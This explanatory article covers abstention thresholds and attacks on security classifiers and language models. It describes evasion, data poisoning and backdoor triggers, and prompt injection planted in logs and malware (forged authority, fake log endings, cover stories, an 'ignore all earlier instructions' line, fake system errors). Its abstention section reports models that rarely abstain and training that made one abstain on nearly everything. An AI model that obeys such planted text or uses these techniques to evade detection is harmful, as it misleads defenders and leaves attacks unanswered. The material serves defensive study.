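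The principle goes back to 1957, when Chow derived the best rule for withholding a verdict, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019). A system following Chow's rule abstains when the expected cost of its best available verdict is higher than the cost of abstaining. The two thresholds above apply that rule to mistakes of unequal cost. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) related the share of cases a system declines to the share it gets wrong.

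The same rule can be used to work out the relative costs implied by an existing threshold. Canale's basic system closed alerts at a "benign" confidence of 0.7, which allows up to a 30% chance of an attack if the confidence scores are calibrated. Closing alerts at that threshold makes sense only if a missed attack costs at most 3.3 times as much as an analyst's review. The stricter threshold of 0.9 raises that limit to ten times. If a missed attack costs 2,000 times as much as a review, as in the example here, the system should close an alert only when its confidence is at least 99.95%.

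Few systems could justify such a figure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of a group of closed alerts are attacks, a tester would have to check about 6,000 of them and find no attacks. The cost rule therefore depends most on very high and very low probabilities, which are the hardest to verify.

### When reviewers err or run out of time

Suppose the reviewer clears a share m of real threats and confirms a share h of harmless cases as threats. The expected cost of review is then

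r + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × h × C_FP

With m = 10% and h = 5%, the range in which review is the best option shrinks from 0.05–95% to about 0.11–8.2%. For a case with a 50% chance of being a threat, the expected cost of review rises from 5 to 507.5 because the reviewer may dismiss a real attack, while raising the alarm immediately has an expected cost of only 50. Even if the reviewer misses only 1% of threats, cases with more than about a 46% chance of being a threat should not go to review. When misses are very costly, a fallible reviewer is best used on cases that the system would otherwise clear or barely act on.

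The people picked out in the screening example now fall just below the review range, so reviewing them is no longer worthwhile. A modest change in the reviewer's accuracy reversed the decision, even though the scanner and the costs stayed the same.

Reviewers may also be unable to handle every case in the range. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compared three ways of stating the problem: a fixed cost per review, a ceiling on average cost among the cases decided automatically, and a minimum share of cases that the system must decide itself. The paper proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system ranks cases by the expected cost of its best verdict and sends those above a threshold to review.

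That ranking can differ from ranking cases by how uncertain the system is. If both mistakes cost the same, the reviewer should see the cases closest to 50% first. But if a false alarm costs 100 and a missed threat costs 10,000, a case with a 50% chance of being a threat has an expected cost of only 50, because the system can raise the alarm. A case with a 1% chance has an expected cost of 99 if the system raises the alarm and 100 if it clears the case, so the reviewer should see that case first.

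A shortage of review time in effect raises the cost of each review. If the team has time only for cases in which a correct review saves more than 40 units before subtracting the review's own cost, r becomes 40 and the range narrows to 0.4–60%. Economists call this the shadow price of a limited resource. Unlike an hourly wage, it accounts for the fact that time spent on one alert is not available for another.

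### Do language models take costs into account?

An operator can apply these rules outside a language model or tell the model the costs and let it decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the second approach in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), using a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, and they varied λ from 0.1 to 100. A model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

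The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence stayed about the same across penalties, as it should, since a penalty does not make an answer less likely to be correct. But the models failed to act on that confidence, and explicitly instructing them to use it when deciding whether to abstain changed little.

Wang and colleagues then applied the optimal rule outside the models, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more. They divided each score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that abstained on every question would score 0.

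| Model | Model decides | Outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Average of all ten models | −0.73 | −0.19 |

The outside rule cut the average loss by about three-quarters, but every model would still have done better by refusing every question. The rule relied on the models' own confidence, which was far too high on these questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, three models scored slightly above 0 at high penalties. On easy school mathematics there was little to gain, and the rule slightly hurt GPT-5 nano, which was underconfident. All ten models date from 2025, and several are small versions.

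Other studies have found that models respond somewhat to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often when the required confidence was higher. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained. The paper also cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to answer.

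Making a model abstain more often is much easier than making it abstain at the right times. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models had mainly responded to the wording, so an evaluator who looked only at the rise to 91% might wrongly conclude that they had become cautious about serious mistakes.

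*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that combined a request for confidence, a stated reward for abstaining and a short list of honesty principles. On questions about obscure facts, the prompt reduced the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%, with the model answering 56% of the questions. At the same answer rate, an external threshold on the model's stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% of answers wrong, but the combined prompt did better for the other two models tested.

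The model again responded oddly to the size of the rewards and penalties. In a version without the principles, multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 left the error rate at about 42%, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 reduced it to 29%. Abstaining then earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, so the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

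Training can also go wrong in the opposite direction, making a model abstain too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that solved about 70% of a set of problems, so answering broke even at a penalty of 2.34 for wrong answers. Trained with four times that penalty, the model learned to abstain on at least 99% of problems, including those it had solved in all eight attempts. With a quarter of the break-even penalty, it hardly abstained at all. Moon trained a different model with four stated thresholds, and it answered less as the threshold rose. But when he also asked for short replies, it went back to answering 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

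This evidence favours keeping the costs and the threshold outside the model, where an operator can inspect and change them. An outside rule still needs good probabilities. In Moon's tests, the rule clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when he calibrated the models' confidence on answers to the same questions. When he calibrated their confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the rule to a harder set, it did worse at a threshold of 75% than abstaining on every question. None of these experiments involved security cases or an attacker.

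### Objections to putting numbers on mistakes

Reasonable people disagree about how bad a mistake is. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models and 25 people which of several questions would have the worst consequences if an AI system got them wrong. Across 1,500 questions, the models' and people's rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ranking of 20 AI models also depended on the penalty chosen for an unnecessary refusal. It was fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards.

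People can disagree about the cost ratio and still make the same decision. If estimates put a miss at 10 to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold ranges from 9% to 0.1%. A case with a 20% chance of being a threat is above the threshold on any of these estimates, so the dispute affects only cases between 0.1% and 9%. Every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. Setting a gun detector to alert the police only when the chance of a gun is at least 90% implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

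Careless accounting can also produce costs that contradict each other. Elkan found an example in a widely used set of German credit data. Its cost table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, but the bank's balance is the same after either refusal because no money changes hands. The table counted the lost profit from refusing a good customer as a cost, but used a different starting point for refusing a bad one. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome against the situation before the decision.

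A harder objection is that the costs often fall on different people. In the card example, the $20 is the bank's estimate of its own loss from annoying a customer, but the customer may have been stranded without money for a train home. Similarly, a school that buys a gun detector gains protection from shootings, but much of the harm from false alarms falls on the students whom armed police stop by mistake. The total cost can include the harm to these people, but it doesn't show whether the same few people suffer most of the mistakes.

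Some losses are also irreversible. Using expected cost means treating a small chance of killing an innocent person as equivalent to some number of wasted hours, and many people would reject any such equivalence. Even those who accept it should treat reversible actions differently. Suspending an account for ten minutes does little harm if the alert is false and gives an analyst time to investigate, whereas nobody can undo an air strike. The same calculation can include more options. The operator estimates the cost of each possible action for a threat and for a harmless case, then chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. A temporary suspension may then be the best response to evidence that would not justify a permanent one.

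The calculation also treats p as fixed, but an attacker can change it. If a system clears every file that scores below 0.05%, malware authors can design files to score just under that threshold. Files in that range may then be far more dangerous than past files with the same score. Elkan's correction for a new base rate fails too, because it assumes that threats have become more or less common but still look the same.

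Attackers can also exploit how a system responds to uncertainty. They may fill the review queue with suspicious but harmless cases, which makes reviewers' time scarcer and pushes other cases out. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that AI agents can abstain far too often when the material they read contains warnings about risk. Axelsson mentions an older version of the problem, in which burglars do better to test an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

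### Setting a ceiling on one kind of error

The Neyman–Pearson approach requires no cost estimates. An organisation sets a ceiling on one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Suppose it can tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless cases. It runs the detector on a large set of cases known to be harmless and chooses the threshold that only 0.1% of them exceed. It then measures how many real threats the detector catches at that threshold.

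Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule under such a ceiling ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the case were a threat than if it were harmless. The cost-based rule uses the same ranking. It raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio is at least

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

In the screening example, with costs of 100 and 10,000, this is about 1,000. A scanner beep has a likelihood ratio of only 95, meaning it is 95 times as common for armed people as for unarmed ones. The two approaches therefore lead to different points on the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. A ceiling is easier to state when people can't agree on costs, but it still implies a ratio between them.

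Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is acceptable. In Axelsson's network, a limit of 0.1% would allow 100 false alarms a day against two intrusions. A limit on false alarms also doesn't prevent missed intrusions, because a detector that never raises an alarm would meet any such limit. The organisation therefore also has to decide what detection rate would make the system worth using.

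A limit on the average error rate must be stricter than a limit on the risk of each verdict. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends allowing an error rate equal to the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If abstaining costs 5 and an error costs 100, that rate is 5%. This is the right limit for each verdict but too loose as an average, because very safe verdicts can offset others with a risk well above 5%, which would have been cheaper to review.

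A ceiling on the rate of mistakes suits harms that an organisation is unwilling to trade against savings. A school that screens 200,000 entries a year could allow at most one mistaken armed response a year, or 0.0005% of entries, and use costs to decide which other alerts a guard should check. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets this ceiling would take about 600,000 harmless entries, or three years of records, without a mistaken armed response.

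A limit on the miss rate is harder to verify. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 5% of weapons takes about 60 real weapons without a miss. If one person in 100,000 is armed, it would take about six million screenings to encounter that many. Testers can bring their own weapons instead, but the result then applies only to the ways they hid them, and an attacker could hide one differently.

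## How do attackers steer the system's verdict?

An attacker's options depend on which part of a security system they can reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, wants and knows. An attacker may control the input, such as a file they send to a victim. They may control some of the data the system learns from, which makes poisoning possible. Or they may control sources the system consults while it works, such as web pages and threat reports.

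In the taxonomy, an integrity violation makes the system produce the wrong answer the attacker wants. In a security judgement, that can be a missed threat or a false alarm. An availability breakdown stops people from getting timely, reliable answers. Other attacks extract private data or a copy of the model. These don't change a verdict by themselves, but an attacker with a copy of a detector can test attacks on it unobserved.

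| Attacker controls | To cause a miss | To cause a false alarm | To prevent an analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Disguise malware as ordinary software | Make harmless material resemble a threat | Add text that makes a language model refuse |
| The training data | Teach the system to clear files with a hidden mark | Teach a spam filter that ordinary words indicate spam | Corrupt so many examples that the system becomes useless |
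| The sources consulted | Plant a document that calls a malicious program legitimate | Publish fabricated reports of new threats | Plant text that sends the model on a long, pointless task |

Some attacks fit more than one cell. If a poisoned filter blocks so much legitimate email that staff switch it off, the attacker has both caused false alarms and put the filter out of use. A log entry can also be both the case being judged and a source that a language model reads.

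### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed system misjudges it. Let f(x) be a detector's malware score for a file x, and let t be the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The attacker starts with malware that the detector catches and looks for an altered version, x′, that solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t and x′ ∈ W

Here d measures the size of the change, and W is the set of files that still do what the attacker needs. To cause a false alarm, the attacker starts with a harmless file and requires f(x′) ≥ t instead.

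Alternatively, the attacker can fix the largest acceptable change, ε, and push the score as low as possible:

minimise f(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ W

An attacker can produce a file that the detector clears with high confidence, rather than one that scores just under the threshold. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown how to evade simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found efficient ways to evade neural networks.

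Suppose a simple detector computes a raw score z = 3k + 2e − 0.5b − 1. Here k is 1 if a program records keystrokes, e is 1 if it encrypts its contents, and b is the number of common library functions it lists. A program that does both and lists two functions has a raw score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of malware. Removing the keystroke recording would reduce the score, but a program that steals passwords may need it. The attacker can instead list seven more common functions, which the program never has to use. This lowers z to −0.5 and the probability to 38% without changing how the malware works.

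An attacker who knows this formula can see at once which change takes the least effort. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each part of the input, and repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that best moves the score toward the desired verdict. This is called a white-box attack because the attacker knows how the model works inside.

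In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same. Hiding the score makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, find inputs that mislead it and try them on the real system. Researchers used this method to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

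Real attackers often use methods much simpler than solving an optimisation problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images to evade it. The detector had passed all of these samples to analysts, so they don't show how many altered pages it cleared with confidence.

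Attackers also try to fool face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man later used wigs to get the service to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud.

### Why programs and network traffic are harder to alter

An attacker can slightly change the brightness of every pixel in an image, and it will still look the same to a person. Program code tolerates much less change, because one altered byte can turn an instruction into a different one and crash the program. The set W in the formulas above represents the requirement that the program still run, which rules out most of the changes that would work on an image.

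Many malware detectors judge a file by a list of measurements, called features, such as its size and the functions it lists. An attacker might use an optimisation method to find measurements that would pass, but must then build a working program that has them. Researchers call finding the measurements an attack in feature space and building the program an attack in problem space. A test that only alters the measurements can exaggerate the danger, because some of the measurements that pass may not match any working program. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Pierazzi and colleagues, who defined problem-space attacks formally and built working examples with Android malware.

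An attacker can't change each measurement of network traffic independently. For example, the total number of bytes in a connection equals the number of packets times their average size. The receiving computer must also still be able to process the message. Two studies found that methods taken directly from image recognition produced impossible traffic, so the researchers built these constraints into their search for attacks.

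To fool a system that uses cameras, an altered object has to mislead it from several angles and distances and in changing light. Researchers have done this with printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and with black and white stickers on road signs.

These constraints make evasion harder but not impossible. In one respect, malware authors have more freedom than people who attack image classifiers. An altered image usually has to look normal to a person, but few people read the raw bytes of a program. A malware author can therefore add a lot of data, as long as it doesn't affect how the program runs.

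### Poisoning what the system learns

Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, so it can affect cases the attacker never touches. Security systems are exposed to it because they need recent examples of attacks, and attackers produce those examples.

Suppose a spam filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" appears in 100 of the spam messages and 1,000 of the legitimate ones, so only 9% of the messages containing it are spam. Attackers then send 2,000 more spam messages containing the word. Once the filter has learned from these too, 68% of the messages with "invoice" are spam, and the filter may start to block real invoices. Vassilev and colleagues trace this kind of attack to a 2008 study in which researchers filled spam with long sequences of words from legitimate email.

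The added messages in this example were spam and were labelled correctly. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels. Malware authors also don't control the labels when they submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, which label the files with antivirus software.

Attackers can also exploit retraining. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor data because normal readings shift as the plant changes. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

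An attacker can also use poisoning to install a backdoor. They add training examples that share a hidden mark, called a trigger, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. The model may then classify malware that carries the trigger as harmless. Severi and colleagues did this to several types of malware classifier for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps, without controlling how any training examples were labelled. They chose the triggers with explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature influences a model's verdict.

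Poisoning that damages a whole model usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. A backdoor affects only files that contain the trigger, so a backdoored detector can do well in the same tests and still let the attacker's files through.

### When the suspect writes the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is analysing as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database treats text from a web form as a command. Prompt injection exploits the weakness in language models. It is indirect when the attacker places instructions in material that the model will read later, without using the model themselves.

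Security evidence already contains words chosen by the suspect, so an attacker doesn't have to plant text in a stranger's private documents, which can be difficult. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, from May 2026, measured how those words can affect an AI system's verdict. It assumed an attacker who could send traffic to an organisation's public servers but had no password, no access to the internal network and no knowledge of the exact prompt.

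The researchers generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and attempts to insert database commands. They added text to one attacker-controlled field of each malicious log and gave the logs to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers tested every combination of these three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four defences. This made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs.

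Two kinds of planted text mostly failed. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify a malicious log as benign, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. Orders disguised as encoded data never worked. These low success rates also suggest that the model rarely misclassified these logs on its own, so the errors described below are mainly due to the planted text.

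The other two were much more effective. Forged authority was a claim that someone senior in security had approved the activity. Forged structure was text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a fake analyst's conclusion. The table shows how often each succeeded. Success meant that the model called an attack benign, omitted it from a summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing.

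| Task and planted text | Simplest prompt | Fields marked as untrusted | Suspicious phrases also removed | Fields marked, answers restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
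| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the remaining risk because half of the conditions used text that almost never worked. An attacker who used only forged authority and forged structure would have succeeded about 51% of the time against the simplest prompt and 24% against the defence with the best average. That defence, which restricted the model to a fixed set of answers, was not the best for every task. In classification, forged authority succeeded 33% of the time against it and 15% against marking the fields alone, a difference larger than the sampling error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

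Summaries were the most vulnerable output. With forged structure and the simplest prompt, most manipulated summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Hardly any carried an explicit "benign" label, so a monitoring tool that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

The study used artificial logs and a single small model from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Such figures go out of date quickly, as the researchers showed when they built a simulated analyst based on earlier published results. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification, but none succeeded with the real model.

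### Tests on newer models

Newer models also resist crude orders, but a plausible story can still mislead some of them. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on malicious Windows programs. Each model received a summary of a file's properties, including the functions it lists and any readable text, and returned a verdict of benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown. They added a passage that the program never runs. The passage presented the file as part of a legitimate security product and explained its suspicious abilities as normal for one, but gave the model no orders.

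Gemini judged 35 of the 50 unaltered programs malicious. Explicit orders changed none of those 35 verdicts to benign, while the cover story changed 30. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never answered "benign", but with the cover story present, GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 files below "malicious" and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 below it. The story may not have caused all of these lower ratings, because the researchers had selected the files by Gemini's original verdicts, not the other two models'. A "suspicious" rating can still help an attacker if analysts review files rated "malicious" first. The story also lowered both models' stated confidence in some unchanged verdicts.

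Cover stories worked better when they explained the evidence. A vague claim that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of Gemini's verdicts to benign, and a claim that it belonged to an authorised security test changed 51%. An early version of the security-product story changed 83%, probably because real security products also monitor keyboards and screens. When the researchers adapted the story to 40 malicious Linux programs, whose behaviour matched it less well, Gemini classified 16 of them as benign.

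Telling the model to be sceptical helped only partly. Choi and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that attackers control the text inside a file and that it should verify any claim a file makes about itself. In a side-by-side comparison, this cut benign verdicts from 29 to 15 of the 35. They used a fixed cover story and one attempt per file, so an attacker who could try several versions might do better. On the other hand, the models judged the files without running them, and the cover story doesn't change what a program does when it runs.

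The cover stories in Canale's simulations also worked even though the triage model's prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. Canale used two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, so the problem extends beyond models from 2024 and 2025.

Attackers can also automate the search for persuasive wording. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure started with a list of candidate phrases and measured how likely the answer they wanted was with each one. They kept the best phrases, recombined them and repeated the process. Ordinary evasion uses the same kind of optimisation, but on numerical features instead of sentences. The planted text must also survive compilation from source code into a working program, which is another case of the constraint W.

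Crawford and colleagues targeted an AI agent that used the small model Qwen3-8B to describe what a program does from its reconstructed code. Their search found text that, when planted, made the agent report that a program which creates a file adds two numbers. The same text also misled a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, without a new search. The experiment covered only four short demonstration programs, and Crawford and colleagues note that a human analyst would easily notice the planted text. The experiment shows that the search can be automated, but not how well the method would work on real malware.

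### Attempts in real malware

Malware authors have begun to plant text aimed at language models in their programs, but the published cases contain far more evidence of attempts than of success. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example called Skynet, which an anonymous user uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus tools. The program contained an instruction to ignore all earlier ones and report no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The program looked unfinished, since it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. The researchers could only speculate about why the author had included the instruction.

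By 2026, similar text had appeared in more capable malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac program that can steal passwords and browser data and give its operator remote control. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, is highly confident that the program belongs to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages reporting expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. They imitate the format of messages from the software that runs the AI model analysing the program. The apparent aim is to make the model conclude that its session has broken down, so that it stops early or refuses to continue.

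SentinelLABS didn't report testing whether these messages work on any model. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal still didn't detect the file when the analysis was published, but they look for known patterns and don't follow instructions in text, so their failure to detect it isn't evidence that the messages worked.

GuardBreaker exploits a model's safety training. The security company ESET found the technique in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contains a comment, which has no effect when the script runs, asking for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The attackers apparently hoped that a model analysing the script would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET infers that the group expected the target to use an AI system in its defences, but gives no evidence that the target did or that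 any model refused.

Other attackers have tried to overload the model with text. ESET mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its text limit before reaching the malicious part.

Published cases probably understate how often such attempts succeed, because a file that a model wrongly cleared may never reach researchers. Still, nobody has shown that Skynet, Gaslight or GuardBreaker caused a real organisation to miss an attack.

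An attack that prevents analysis works only if the organisation treats a missing result as harmless. ESET advises further checks when the analysis of a file produces no output, though many such files could then fill the review queue.

### False alarms from fabricated reports

Threat-intelligence systems collect reports of new vulnerabilities and attacks so that defenders can prepare. Many use social media, forums and blogs as well as official sources, because informal sources can be faster. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) cites research that found security-relevant posts on Twitter up to 148 days before the US national vulnerability database disclosed the flaws. But anyone can publish on these sites, including people who want the system to raise a false alarm.

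Shafee and colleagues studied systems in which a classifier first decides whether a text concerns security. Texts that pass go to a dashboard, where analysts check them before the organisation acts. The researchers used chatbots to write texts that had nothing to do with a security problem but looked as if they did. In one of their examples, an announcement of a software upgrade borrows the technical jargon and numbering style of a vulnerability notice. They express the attacker's task as

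maximise L(f(x̂), y)

where x̂ is the altered text, f(x̂) is the classifier's answer, y is the correct answer and L is a loss that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. They also kept each altered text similar to the original, so that it would still look realistic.

A specialised classifier wrongly labelled up to 97% of the deceptive texts as security-related, and ChatGPT-4o wrongly labelled 75%. Because these texts were written to deceive, the false-alarm rates don't show how often ordinary posts would cause the same mistake. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model now.

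A better classifier would solve only part of the problem, because it decides whether a text is about security, not whether it is true. Even a perfect classifier would let through a false report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a real product. Somebody has to check the claim itself, and Shafee and colleagues recommend doing so before the false report spreads through the rest of the system.

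One successful deception can also lead to others. An attacker can flood the dashboard with fabricated reports until analysts struggle to find the real ones. If the organisation later retrains its classifier on fabricated reports that the system accepted, the next version will be worse, and the attacker will have poisoned it without direct access to the training data.

Confirmed cases of attackers deliberately poisoning threat-intelligence platforms are rarely made public, according to Shafee and colleagues. False reports getting through are better documented. Criminals have repeatedly announced data thefts that were invented or based on old leaks, and news outlets and intelligence feeds have sometimes passed on the claims before anyone verified them. Defenders then spent time on breaches that had never happened, while genuine warnings waited.

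## Can attackers manipulate the system's stated confidence?

The system's confidence often determines who handles a case. An attacker who moves that confidence across either of the two review thresholds described earlier changes what happens to the case, even if the verdict stays the same.

For example, the simple malware detector from the discussion of evasion put the probability of malware at 95% for a program that records keystrokes and encrypts its contents. If the program's author also lists three common library functions, the probability falls to 82%. The verdict is still "malicious", but an organisation that blocks files automatically only at 90% or above would now queue this one for an analyst.

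Attacks on confidence are also harder to notice than ordinary evasion. An organisation that checks a sample of past cases may spot the drop in accuracy when attackers change verdicts, but accuracy doesn't drop when they change only the confidence.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, defined two kinds of attack. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty that a system reports, so that wrong verdicts escape review. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that correct verdicts look unreliable. Both fit one formula:

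minimise γ × U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here x is the input, δ is the attacker's change to it, ε limits the size of that change and U is the reported uncertainty. Setting γ to 1 gives an overconfidence attack, and setting it to −1 gives an underconfidence attack. Unlike the evasion formula, this one has no condition on the verdict.

Ledda and colleagues give the example of software that counts people in surveillance video of a crowd, for police monitoring the crowd's safety. In bad light the software may count too few people, but it should also report high uncertainty, so officers know to disregard the count. After an overconfidence attack, they would trust a count that is too low.

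An underconfidence attack does harm by sending analysts cases they don't need to review. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and passes the 200 with low confidence to analysts. If an attacker lowers its confidence in another 500, the queue more than triples. The system judged most of the added cases correctly, so the analysts keep finding nothing wrong. They may then stop taking low confidence seriously, or stop using the system.

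An attacker's options depend on which inputs they control. Someone who controls only their own files can try to make the system confident that their malware is harmless, or submit hundreds of harmless files that look borderline. To lower the system's confidence in other people's cases, an attacker needs access to something shared, such as a camera feed or the instructions given to a language model.

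When a detector produces a single malware score, lowering the score far enough evades detection, and lowering it further makes the detector more confident in its wrong "benign" verdict. This kind of overconfidence attack is therefore a stronger form of evasion. The two attacks differ when the system measures confidence separately, for example by the disagreement within an ensemble, because the attacker must then manipulate both the score and the confidence measure.

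### Making the wrong verdicts the most confident

An attacker can ruin a system's confidence without changing any of its verdicts, as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, demonstrated with image classifiers. Their attack is called ACE, short for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It relies on the decision boundary, which separates the inputs that receive one verdict from those that receive another. A classifier is usually least confident about inputs near the boundary. ACE moves correctly classified images towards it and wrongly classified images away from it, in three steps:

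1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its current verdict.
2. Change every pixel by a small amount ε. If the verdict is correct, choose the direction that lowers confidence, and if it is wrong, the direction that raises it.
3. Check the verdict. If it has changed, halve ε and try again. If the verdict still changes after 15 attempts, leave the image as it was.

Suppose a system sends every verdict with a confidence below 0.9 to an analyst, who always corrects mistakes:

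| Verdicts | Confidence before the attack | Confidence after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 correct | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 2 wrong | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Before the attack, the analyst reviews the system's two mistakes and corrects both. After the attack, the analyst instead reviews the eight cases the system got right, and both mistakes go uncorrected. The system's own accuracy is 80% before and after the attack.

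ACE needs smaller changes than evasion because it doesn't have to move an image across the decision boundary. Partial success also helps the attacker, because every wrong verdict that newly ranks above a correct one makes the confidence ranking less useful.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. In the strongest test, they had full knowledge of a network called EfficientNet, which classified 78% of the photographs correctly. They changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range. If a user had then kept only the 20% of verdicts with the highest confidence, almost all of those would have been wrong, even though only 22% of all the verdicts were wrong.

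The attack also worked without knowledge of the network's internals. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten substitute networks and needed only the verdicts from EfficientNet itself. Averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, the error rate among the verdicts a user would keep rose from 7% to 30%, although this took changes of up to 5% of the colour range.

Training a network to abstain did not protect it from the ACE attack. SelectiveNet learns which images to reject while it learns to classify the others. In one white-box test, ACE raised SelectiveNet's error rate on the images it accepted from 0.7% to 8.3%.

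ACE requires the attacker to know which verdicts are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could estimate this with another accurate model, or could ignore the truth and raise confidence in one answer. Malware authors already know that their own files are malicious. However, the experiments altered both correctly classified and misclassified images, and malware authors can't normally alter other people's files. They could therefore carry out only the half of ACE that makes the system more confident in its misses, unless they had also compromised a shared data source.

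### Attacks on other measures of confidence

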